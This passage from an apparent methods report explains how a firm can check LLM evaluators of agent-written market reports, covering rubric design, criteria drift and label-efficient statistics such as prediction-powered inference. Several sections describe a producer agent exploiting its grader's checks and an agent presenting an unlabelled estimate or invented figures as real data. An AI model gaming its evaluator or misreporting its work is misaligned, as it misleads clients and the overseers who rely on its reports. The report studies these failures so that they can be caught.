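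When judges' errors are equally variable and have an average correlation of ρ, J judges are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four judges in Afrin and Shihab's tests were worth about 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

Afrin and Shihab also had judges choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging five judges' scores, rather than using one judge's, made the chosen attempts' scores much less inflated but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. The five-judge average picked a correct attempt for 10% of the problems, though about 37% had at least one. The model producing the attempts got only 3% of them right, so a firm shouldn't expect the same figures.

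### Which safeguards help?

The producer usually makes whatever fixes it can in the first round or two, so the firm loses little by limiting resubmissions. Three submissions is a reasonable limit, but the firm can often stop sooner. Nowicki and Bhat warn that if the grader keeps finding the same kind of fault, the writer can't act on the feedback. A report that fails the same criterion twice for the same reason should therefore go to a person, as should one that reaches the limit without passing.

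The firm can also require the evaluator to pass the work more than once. *VeriMath* (2026), a system for writing maths exam questions, requires repeated passes and allows at most three repairs. As with adding a second evaluator, the benefit depends on how often both verdicts are wrong together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, requiring two passes on the same submission would cut a 20% false-pass rate to 8.8%.

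*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) offers a more careful rule. The rule turns the evaluator's recent scores into a number that measures how much they differ from the scores of known defective work. For defective work this number averages at most 1, so it reaches 100 at most 1% of the time. If the firm allows five submissions and releases a report only when the number reaches 100, the chance of a false pass over the whole run is at most 5%, however the producer adapts. With one submission, a threshold of 20 would give the same protection.

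The rule needs data from past runs in which someone has established which submissions were sound, and future runs have to resemble those runs. If the producer agent were newly trained, the rule would need new data. Hegazy and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data and protein design, not on client reports.

Withholding some criteria from the producer makes it harder for the producer to tailor its work to the evaluator's checks. But if the evaluator's comments reveal a withheld criterion, the producer can tailor its next draft to that criterion, so failures on withheld criteria should go to a person instead. The producer should still know the requirements, because withholding them would cause needless failures. For example, the firm can tell the producer to use every client file without revealing how the evaluator will check.

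A separate final evaluator helps for a similar reason, as long as its comments never reach the producer. It can also reveal whether the producer is learning to exploit the first evaluator. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge passes but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. If one judge is just more lenient, the two scores will differ by a steady amount, so a widening gap suggests that the producer is exploiting the training judge. Errors that both judges make won't show up in the gap.

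Human checks on late passes look especially worthwhile. In the firm's example, reviewing the roughly ten reports that passed on the third submission would uncover about five defective ones, whereas ten released reports chosen at random would contain 0.3 on average. But another 20 defective reports passed the first time, so the firm can't limit its human checks to late passes.

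## Does a person need to review the rubric?

An evaluator agent can apply every criterion correctly and still pass a bad report, because the criteria may not cover what is wrong with it. If the research firm's rubric doesn't mention undisclosed estimates, a report that contains one can get full marks.

Let m be the share of defective reports whose faults no criterion covers. Judged by the rubric, these reports look sound, so the evaluator passes them at the same rate as sound ones, s. If it passes a share α_c of the other defective reports, then

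α = ms + (1 − m)α_c

With m = 0.12, a flawless evaluator (s = 1 and α_c = 0) would still pass 12 of the firm's 100 defective reports. A stronger model or a second evaluator using the same rubric would pass them too. Besides missing criteria, a rubric can have wrong ones, and applying those carefully leads the evaluator to reject good work or prefer bad work.

A model can write a rubric in seconds. The evidence is divided on whether a person then needs to look at it.

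### The same judges with different rubrics

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. The pairs covered chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety, and came from collections in which people had already made that choice. The researchers kept pairs that were hard to judge, for example because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.

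Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most finished rubrics had four to six criteria. Each model then judged the pairs of answers with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model chose the same answer as people.

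| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain, human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

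Without a rubric, two judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. This is less surprising given that the researchers had looked for pairs in which the worse answer seemed better.

The human rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points. They also mattered more than the choice of judge, since GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did better with a human rubric than any other judge did with its own. Most judges gained only 2 to 7 points from writing their own rubric instead of using none, though DeepSeek gained 19.

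People also did badly with the generated rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human evaluators chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs.

Part of human rubrics' advantage may arise because people also decided which answers were better. A human rubric could predict human preferences more accurately than a model's rubric even on a matter of taste. But the people who wrote the criteria hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't have just described the winner.

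### Why writing more rubrics didn't help

Pooling many model-written rubrics didn't fill the gaps when Zhang and colleagues tried it. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Having the model revise its rubric didn't help either.

If each generated rubric had an independent 10% chance of including a necessary criterion, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of 32 rubrics included it (1 − 0.9³²). If the model never generates the criterion, adding rubrics won't help. The flat results suggest that many of the missing criteria have almost no chance of being generated. More rubrics also add more unimportant criteria, which can outweigh the important ones.

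The researchers compared rubrics from five automatic methods with human rubrics. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubric. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily bad, and the model that did the matching agreed with people only 79% of the time. Still, adding human criteria helped. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

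### The impossible converter

In one RubricBench case, a user asked for Java code that would convert any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "handle all the cases". No simple program can do that. The first answer was a partial converter, described as handling everything. The second was a converter for a defined subset of queries, with a statement that the full task wasn't feasible.

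The human rubric required an answer to acknowledge that "all cases" was unrealistic, state which queries it covered, and provide code for those. The model's rubric required complete coverage, along with a particular software library and a particular programming pattern that the user had not mentioned. A judge using the human rubric would choose the second answer, but the model, using its own rubric, accepted the first and rejected the second as incomplete.

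The research firm could run into the same problem if a client asked for heat pump sales in every Polish municipality and the figures existed only by region. A report with invented figures would pass a rubric that required "a sales figure for each municipality," while a report that explained that only regional figures exist would fail.

Another user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required asking the user for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer based on an assumed rate of 3%.

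In both cases the model took the request at face value and wrote criteria for carrying it out. The safety results fit this pattern: Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs with generated rubrics, but on about 90% with human rubrics, which included criteria for when to refuse.

### Errors that remain with a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, no judge got more than about 85% of the pairs right. Ambiguous pairs can explain only part of the shortfall, since people using the same rubrics reached 92% on the sample.

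Zhang and colleagues describe several ways judges misapplied a correct rubric. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both answers failed a requirement the rubric treated as essential, and the judge chose between them by counting how many of the five criteria each had met. When two answers met every criterion, a judge made up a new criterion to separate them.

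Deciding whether to release a single report never requires a tie-breaker, but the other two errors can easily occur. The firm can guard against them with *blocking criteria*, which a report must meet whatever its total score. The evaluator should return a separate verdict on each criterion, and ordinary code should combine the verdicts. Good writing then can't offset a wrong headline figure, though the evaluator can still misjudge whether the figure is wrong.

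### Experts who accepted generated rubrics

The business-case study in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* makes generated rubrics look much better. A model wrote a rubric for each of 615 questions from business school cases, based on the solution supplied to instructors. Three people experienced in grading such work then checked a sample. Each wrote a rubric and used it to grade an AI answer before seeing the generated rubric or the automated score.

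On the ten assignments that all three completed, they rated every generated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 96% of comparisons, they considered the generated rubric closely aligned with their own, or different but still valid. The automated judge was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than they were, which is about two-thirds of one criterion, given that their own rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria.

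The instructors' solutions probably explain much of the difference from RubricBench. An expert had already decided what a good answer should contain, and the model only had to turn that into a checklist. In RubricBench, the model had only the instruction. The three graders also had the solution when they wrote their rubrics, so anything it left out could be missing from both their rubrics and the model's.

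The cases may also have been easier, since the graders saw a random sample, stratified by type, rather than questions chosen to mislead a judge. But generated rubrics can make judging worse on ordinary comparisons too. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks. The model averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

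The order of viewing probably doesn't explain this result. Graders who saw the generated rubric first might have adopted its criteria, but the graders in this study wrote their own rubrics first, which should have made it easier for them to notice an omission.

The more important difference is that RubricBench counted wrong choices, whereas the business-case study asked for an opinion of the rubric. An expert can find a rubric acceptable even though it lacks the one criterion that decides a difficult case. Ten assignments is also a very small sample. If a quarter of generated rubrics were unacceptable, a sample of ten would include no unacceptable ones about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

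The study is still good evidence for dividing the work between an AI model and an analyst. If the firm has an analyst's reference answer, the model can draft the rubric from it and the analyst can check the draft. According to the study, though, this kind of grading doesn't check for false statements outside the criteria, so the firm shouldn't expect the rubric to catch every error.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

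Sun and colleagues argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe good answers in general, with criteria such as clarity and completeness that both of the answers being compared may meet. They instead look for criteria that separate a good answer from a slightly worse one.

The researchers started with about 36,600 examples from HelpSteer3, a collection of pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. For each pair, a model proposed criteria that the preferred answer met and the other did not. This produced about 1,000 criteria. A small program then learned which criteria were relevant to which instructions, and how much weight to give each. Over three rounds, they added criteria for pairs that the system had got wrong or only just got right, and for plausible but flawed answers that a model had written to test it.

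To compare two new answers, the system selects six criteria and calculates

F = Σ rᵢwᵢzᵢ

where rᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the instruction, wᵢ is its general weight, and zᵢ measures how much better the first answer does on it. The first answer wins if F is positive.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the learned rubrics scored 82.8% on RubricBench, nearly matching the 83.1% for human rubrics. The judge's own rubrics scored 59.0%. The learned rubrics also worked well with four other judges. Much of the gain came from the weights. When the researchers weighted the six selected criteria equally, the score fell to 64.3%. A model may therefore list sensible criteria but weight them badly. Using a newer model didn't fix this, since GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% with none.

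This is the best evidence that nobody has to write a rubric for each task. The method still depends on people, because it learned from tens of thousands of human choices. RubricBench also takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. The researchers removed overlapping text from the training data, but the remaining examples were still similar in kind to those in the test, whereas the research firm's reports would be a different kind of text.

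The learned rubrics also made different mistakes from the human ones, and did worse on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. When one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the learned rubric ranked a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten text. In another case it gave a higher rank to an answer with tidy subtotals that couldn't be derived from the numbers supplied, which would be a serious fault in a market report. The bank had no criterion for whether an answer did the task or should have asked for missing information.

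The two kinds of rubric led to different choices on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, and on those each was right about half the time. On the 840 pairs where they led to the same choice, that choice was correct 95% of the time. The firm could therefore use a generated rubric as a second opinion. If a report passes under one rubric and fails under the other, an analyst should find out why.

The firm probably doesn't have thousands of paired reports, but it can still ask a model what separates a few reports that analysts released from a few that they held back. An analyst can then decide which of the model's suggestions belong in the rubric.

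### Why one review isn't enough

People's standards change as they read actual work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what those criteria are.

The researchers observed nine practitioners who used language models in their work. Each had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs good or bad, and selects automatic checks that match those marks. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets.

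Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this of only most names. Another had ruled out hashtags and then had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One person marked an output as bad just to be consistent with their earlier marks.

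The study included only nine experienced developers in a short session, so it can't show how common criteria drift is. The developers might have settled on criteria with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the developers changed their criteria in response to particular outputs, and new outputs keep arriving.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) also found drift. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users of services like theirs. Each participant wrote criteria for three tasks from the prompt alone, then read three AI answers to each task and revised the criteria. Five language models did the same. The experts added criteria in response to errors and the lay users in response to gaps, but the models did neither.

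The experts' criteria were also more demanding from the start. For a question about breakfast, one dietitian's criterion required the suggested cereals to have less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar. A model's criterion required "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar in the user's cereal, so an answer could meet it and still recommend a sugary cereal. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had only brief instructions, so current ones may do better.

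The rubric needs further review as agents and clients change. A new producer agent may make different mistakes from the old one, and a new client may care about different things. If the firm changes a criterion, its old pass-or-fail decisions may no longer follow the current standard, so someone has to recheck them before using them to test the evaluator.

### Are reviewers just fitting the rubric to what they saw?

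Some drift may be a mistake. A reviewer who has just read three reports with weak summaries may add two criteria about summaries and overlook a fault that none of the three had. A reviewer may also lower the standard to suit the work. The change from "all" names to "most" may have been a sensible correction, or the participants may have got used to the model's errors.

Szymanski and colleagues found some support for this objection. After reading the answers, experts, lay users and models all wrote criteria about features of those answers, and their criteria became more alike. The researchers warn that models in particular could build the answers' flaws into the rubric.

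Refusing to revise the criteria would be worse, because a reviewer who discovers an undisclosed estimate has learned something about the producer agent that no brief would have revealed. The firm can instead have an analyst write down the essential criteria before reading any reports, which is when the experts in the study drew most on their professional knowledge. After reading some, the analyst should be able to justify each change by what the client needs, such as being able to tell estimates from recorded sales, and not by the fact that most of the reports fail a criterion.

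The work needn't take long. Participants in the study spent about 10 minutes on each task before seeing the answers and 15 minutes afterwards, which is little time for a firm that uses one rubric for hundreds of reports.

### Reviewing a rubric for a client report

Suppose a model has written this rubric for the research firm's market reports, and the firm releases any report that meets at least four of the five criteria.

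1. The cited page supports each market-size claim.
2. Each growth rate follows from the figures shown.
3. The report answers every question in the client's brief.
4. The analysis is thorough and insightful.
5. The summary fits on one page.

The analyst first checks the draft rubric for missing criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), groups criteria by whether they come from the task, from the model's past behaviour or from outside knowledge such as professional standards. The draft covers the task reasonably well but ignores past behaviour. The producer agent once estimated a missing quarter's sales without saying so, and that report would meet all five criteria in the draft. So the analyst adds a sixth, "The report labels every estimated figure as an estimate." To apply it, the evaluator will need the client's files and the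 producer agent's log.

Criterion 4 is too vague. Chen and colleagues say that different evaluators should be able to check a criterion independently and reproduce the result, but two analysts could easily disagree about what is insightful. The analyst replaces it with "The report gives a reason for the growth rate assumed in each forecast." The new criterion is narrower, and a report could meet it with a poor reason. If the firm cares about the quality of the reasoning, a person will have to judge that separately. Concrete wording also leaves less room for self-preference, although GPT-5 favoured its own code even on objective tests.

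A report that fails criterion 1 should not be released. A report that presents a forecast as actual sales could fail it, meet the other four and still go out. One practitioner who used EvalGen similarly distinguished criteria that can sometimes fail from those that "must absolutely pass". The firm now requires a report to meet criterion 1 and at least four of the other five.

The analyst then re-tests the rubric on past reports where the firm already knows the right decision. The reports and results below are invented.

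| Past report | Right decision | Draft rubric | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no material fault | Release | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: forecast presented as actual sales | Hold | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C: unlabelled estimate for a missing quarter | Hold | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D: sound but plainly written, with a summary slightly over a page | Release | Fail | Pass | Pass |
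| E: sound, with sales rounded to the nearest €10 million | Release | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first revision corrects B and D, but C still passes because it meets every criterion except the new one, which is enough under the firm's rule. The analyst therefore makes criterion 6 blocking as well, and requires at least three of the remaining four. This second revision stops C but also rejects E, because the evaluator treats rounded figures as unlabelled estimates. It did so under the first revision too, but E's total score was still high enough to pass. Once the analyst adds that rounding doesn't count as estimating, all five reports get the right decision.

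The evaluator may not follow a revised criterion even if its wording is clear. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers and left the answers unchanged. The judge's verdict should have reversed each time, but it did in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and another small model had written the reversed criteria, so a current evaluator should do much better. The firm can test its own evaluator by taking a report that correctly labels an estimate, deleting the label and running the evaluator again. The verdict on criterion 6 should change from pass to fail, and the other verdicts should stay the same.

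The analyst revised the rubric until it graded five reports correctly, so those reports can't show how well it works on others. The firm should keep some past reports, both sound and defective, out of the review and test the rubric on them afterward. If the rubric does much worse on those, the analyst has fitted it to the first five.

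## How many outputs must people check to know how often the evaluator is wrong?

The research firm would have to check about 225 randomly chosen reports to estimate the share of sound reports to within roughly 4 percentage points. If it also uses the evaluator's verdicts, it might need as few as about 120 checks or more than 225, depending on the method. Measuring the false-pass rate α takes much more checking, because the firm can measure it only on defective reports, which make up one in ten.

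### From the pass rate to the share of sound work

If θ is the true share of sound reports and q is the share that the evaluator passes, the earlier formula for the pass rate becomes

q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

In the running example (s = 0.95, α = 0.20), the pass rate of 87.5% is 2.5 points below the true 90%. It can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the pass rate overstates quality whenever θ is below

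α / (α + 1 − s)

which is 0.80 for this evaluator. If only 60% of the reports were sound, it would pass 65%. The pass rate also changes less than quality does. When θ falls by 10 points, q falls by only 7.5, because s − α is 0.75.

Solving the first equation for θ gives

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

or (0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90. Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

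The firm doesn't know s and α, so people have to *label* some reports, which means deciding for themselves whether each one is sound. Small errors in the measured rates affect the estimate of θ. If the firm put s at 0.92 instead of 0.95, the formula would give θ as 0.94. If s and α are nearly equal, the evaluator treats sound and defective reports almost alike, and no formula can recover θ from its pass rate.

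### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, doesn't require s and α. People label a random sample of the reports, and the firm subtracts the evaluator's average error on that sample from its overall pass rate:

estimate = q − (q_L − θ_L)

Here q_L is the evaluator's pass rate on the labelled sample and θ_L is the share of the sample that people found sound.

Suppose people label 200 reports and, by bad luck, only 176 (88%) are sound, when the true rate is 90%. The evaluator passes 172 of the same 200 (86%), which is 2 points below the rate from people's labels. It passes 87.5% of all reports, so adding the 2 points gives an estimate of 89.5%, closer to the true rate than the 88% from people's labels alone. The estimate improves because the evaluator passed a smaller share of the sample than of all reports, which was a sign that the sample was worse than average.

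With a poor evaluator, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A tuned version therefore scales it by a number λ:

estimate = θ_L + λ(q − q_L)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the evaluator. For the firm's evaluator, the best value is about 0.6. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, no method is more precise than well-tuned PPI. Even plain PPI is more precise than the correction by s and α, unless the evaluator is perfect.

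When the judge is weak, tuned PPI can give much narrower confidence intervals than the correction. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using two LLM judges and only 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction, which left almost all preference rates plausible.

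PPI remains valid even if the evaluator misses the same errors as the producer agent, because people check a random sample whatever the evaluator's verdict. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in simulations. The method's guarantees held when the correlation between the judges' errors was raised from 0.16 to 0.82, and when every judge failed on the same 8% of cases. It needs more human labels when the judges are bad.

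### When old labels stop being safe

The correction assumes that s and α are the same for the new and labelled reports, but allows θ to differ. PPI assumes that the labelled reports are a random sample of the batch being studied.

Suppose quality falls from 90% to 80% and the firm reuses last month's labels. The evaluator's pass rate is now 80%. The correction gives (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 80%, which is correct. PPI adds back last month's error of 2.5 points and gives 82.5%. This is why *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favors the correction despite its lower precision.

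A new producer agent can change s and α as well, because it writes differently and makes different mistakes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an extreme case from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The judge, Mistral Large, read the reasoning behind each answer. On answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, s was 0.988 and α was 0.605. Fiedler then used those rates to correct the judge's pass rate of 69.9% on answers by Gemma 3 12B:

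(0.699 − 0.605) / (0.988 − 0.605) ≈ 0.25

Gemma had answered 77% of the questions correctly. The judge passed only 75% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's, so the correction counted many good answers as bad. The raw pass rate was much closer to Gemma's true accuracy. The corrected figures also put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, when it was 5 points ahead. PPI, using labels on Gemma's own answers, estimated its accuracy at about 81%.

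Fiedler recommends measuring s and α separately for each model, but finding no clear difference between models doesn't make it safe to share labels between them. On the maths questions, the gap between s and α did not clearly differ between Qwen and Gemma, yet sharing Qwen's labels made Gemma appear 9 points behind when the two were almost level.

The research firm should therefore have people label new reports when it changes its producer agent, as the Center for AI Safety's results also suggested. Testing a new evaluator takes less work, because the firm can run it on reports that people have already labelled.

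### Counting the labels

Suppose the firm wants to estimate θ with a *standard error* of 2 percentage points, meaning the estimate falls within about 4 points of the truth 95% of the time. This is still fairly coarse. If the true defect rate is 10%, the firm might estimate anything from 6% to 14%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare two ways of using human labels. The firm can check random reports and count the sound ones, which takes

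θ(1 − θ) / τ² = 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 225 labels

where τ is the standard error. Or it can use the labels to measure s and α, and then correct the evaluator's pass rate. That takes A / τ² labels, where

A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (s − α)²

The first term in the square brackets comes from uncertainty about s, and the second from uncertainty about α. For the firm's evaluator:

1. The first term is 0.90 × √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.196.
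2. The second term is 0.10 × √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.040.
3. Their sum, squared, is 0.236² = 0.0558.
4. Dividing by (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.5625 gives A = 0.0991.
5. Dividing by 0.02² gives 248 labels.

So although the evaluator agrees with the truth on 93.5% of reports, using it this way costs 23 more labels than ignoring it.

In practice, the firm would have to check more than 248 reports. That figure assumes an ideal mix of 206 sound and 42 defective reports, and the firm would have to check about 420 random reports to find 42 defective ones. Those 420 checks would let it estimate θ directly, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. With the correction, a random sample of about 261 reports would reach the target with fewer checks.

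The formula also assumes that the evaluator has graded an unlimited number of reports. The table uses Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to add PPI and the case in which the evaluator has graded 1,000 reports besides the labelled ones.

| Method | Labels needed, unlimited verdicts | Labels needed, 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks by people only | 225 | 225 |
| Correction by s and α, ideal mix | 248 | 482 |
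| Plain PPI | 161 | 222 |
| Tuned PPI | 121 | 133 |

The same evaluator can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by nearly half or not at all, depending on the method. The correction uses people's labels only to estimate s and α, even though the share of sound reports in a random sample is already an estimate of θ. PPI starts from that estimate and improves it.

All these figures are for estimating the long-run share of sound reports. If the firm only wants to know the share among this month's 1,000 reports, direct checking takes about 184 labels, because the checked reports are a sizeable part of the total.

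### Results on real models

Choi and colleagues compared correcting a judge's pass rate with checking answers directly, using eight models that answered up to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs and 413,562 verdicts. Correcting the pass rate took fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar exam with images.

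The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, where the correction needed 31% fewer labels than direct checking. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were correct for 84% of the answers, yet the correction needed four times as many labels as direct checking. Because verdicts also cost money, using the judge in the six successful pairs paid off only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

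This is good evidence that an accurate judge may save no labels, but it doesn't show that judges are useless for estimation. Some of the experiment's assumptions favoured the judges, since Choi and colleagues calculated the error rates from the full answer key and assumed an ideal mix of labels and unlimited verdicts. But they tested only the correction, not PPI, and the judges had no tools. Choosing among fixed answers is also very different from writing a market report. Results vary between tasks too. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, none of seven judges beat human-only checking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini beat it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

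Choi and colleagues also found a way to make direct checking more precise, using the confidence that models state in their answers. They group answers by stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's result by its size. All eight models were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, one by almost 60 points, but stated confidence can still help if more confident answers are more often right.

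With 200 checks on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, the typical error was 2.5 points when the checks were divided among confidence groups in proportion to their size. A purely random sample would have given an error of about 2.8 points. Checking the same number of answers in every group gave an error of 4.6 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence groups and too many checks went to the others.

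The research firm could group its reports by the evaluator's score in the same way. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of work where the judge predicts them poorly, and the firm could do that too. But if people check only low-scoring reports, the firm can't treat the defect rate they find as the rate for all reports.

### A limit on the savings

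The share of labels that tuned PPI can save is ρ², the squared correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the truth:

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / (q(1 − q))

The firm's evaluator has a ρ² of 0.46, which reduces the number of labels needed from 225 to 121. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can save more. The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts and labels on a random sample, and it covers methods that use only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the work.

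They also proved that if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than θ, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed. The theorem compares how often the judge's verdicts are right with how often the model's work is right, which is a fair comparison of ability only when judging the work is about as hard as doing it.

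This limit does not apply to the firm's evaluator, because its 93.5% agreement is higher than the 90% of reports that are sound. It still saves slightly less than half of the labels. A more accurate judge can save more, and one that makes half as many mistakes as the producer could cut the labels to a quarter at best. An evaluator agent with tools might manage this on some criteria, because recomputing a total is easier than writing the report that contains it.

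On two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that judges giving right-or-wrong verdicts never cut the number of outputs people must check by half, except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that give probabilities can save more. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B giving probabilities also cut the number by slightly more than half when it judged Llama 3 70B, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any model that meets its conditions.

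High agreement doesn't guarantee that people can check fewer outputs. If 90% of the firm's reports should pass, an evaluator that passed a random 90% would have exactly the right pass rate and would agree with the truth 82% of the time, but its verdicts would contain no information about which reports should pass.

A better producer agent can also make the evaluator less useful for estimation. If 98% of reports were sound and s and α stayed the same, ρ² would fall to 0.18. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises that below 0.2 a researcher should use the human labels alone or improve the judge and test it again on separate data. Lyu and Thompson's best judge, whose scores explained 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, would fall well below that threshold. The 2026 paper also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition and measure.

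### Measuring the false-pass rate itself

A random sample of 225 reports would contain about 22 defective ones. The standard error of α would then be

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 22) = 0.085

or 8.5 points, so a measured rate of 20% would be compatible with anything from about 3% to 37%. To reduce the standard error to 4 points, the firm needs 100 defective reports, which means checking about 1,000. It can build up that number over several months, provided that the producer agent, the evaluator and the rubric stay the same.

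The firm can get defective reports with less work by planting errors in sound ones. But this only measures how often the evaluator passes planted errors, and real errors may be harder to notice.

Sampling passed and failed work separately can also give a misleading rate. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data-analysis tasks, people checked 225 answers that an LLM judge had passed and 225 that it had failed. They found that 22 of the passed answers were wrong and 9 of the failed answers were right. A simple count of the wrong answers gives

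α = 22 / (22 + 216) = 9%

But the judge failed half of the answers in this sample. Suppose it passed 87.5% of all answers, as the firm's evaluator does, and made errors at the same rate within each group. Then 8.6% of all answers would be false passes (0.875 × 22/225) and 12% would be wrong answers that the judge caught (0.125 × 216/225). The false-pass rate would be 8.6 / 20.6, or 42%. The firm has to weight passed and failed reports by their actual shares before calculating α.

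For clients, the share of released reports that are defective may matter more than α. The firm can estimate this share by checking only passed reports. If the true share is 2.3%, about 220 checks would give a standard error of 1 percentage point.

### Estimating an average and screening each report

An evaluator that doesn't reduce the number of labels people must provide can still be very useful for stopping defective reports. If people checked 225 of the 1,000 reports at random and fixed every defect they found, about 77 of the 100 defective reports would still go out. The evaluator examines all 1,000 and stops 80 of the defective ones, so 20 would go out.

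Screening works if the reports the evaluator fails are much more likely to be defective than the ones it passes. In LongDS-Bench, 96% of the failed answers were wrong, compared with 10% of the passed ones. To estimate θ with the correction, the firm also has to know exactly how often the evaluator makes each kind of error, and it uses most of the labels to measure those error rates.

The firm can therefore use the evaluator to screen reports and use random human checks to measure quality. It should choose the random sample separately from the doubtful-looking reports it sends to people.

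### When people mislabel reports

The calculations so far treat people's labels as the truth. Suppose instead that the firm's analysts pass 97% of sound reports and 15% of defective ones. Choi and colleagues apply the same equation to people as to an evaluator, which gives the share that the analysts would call sound:

0.97 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.888

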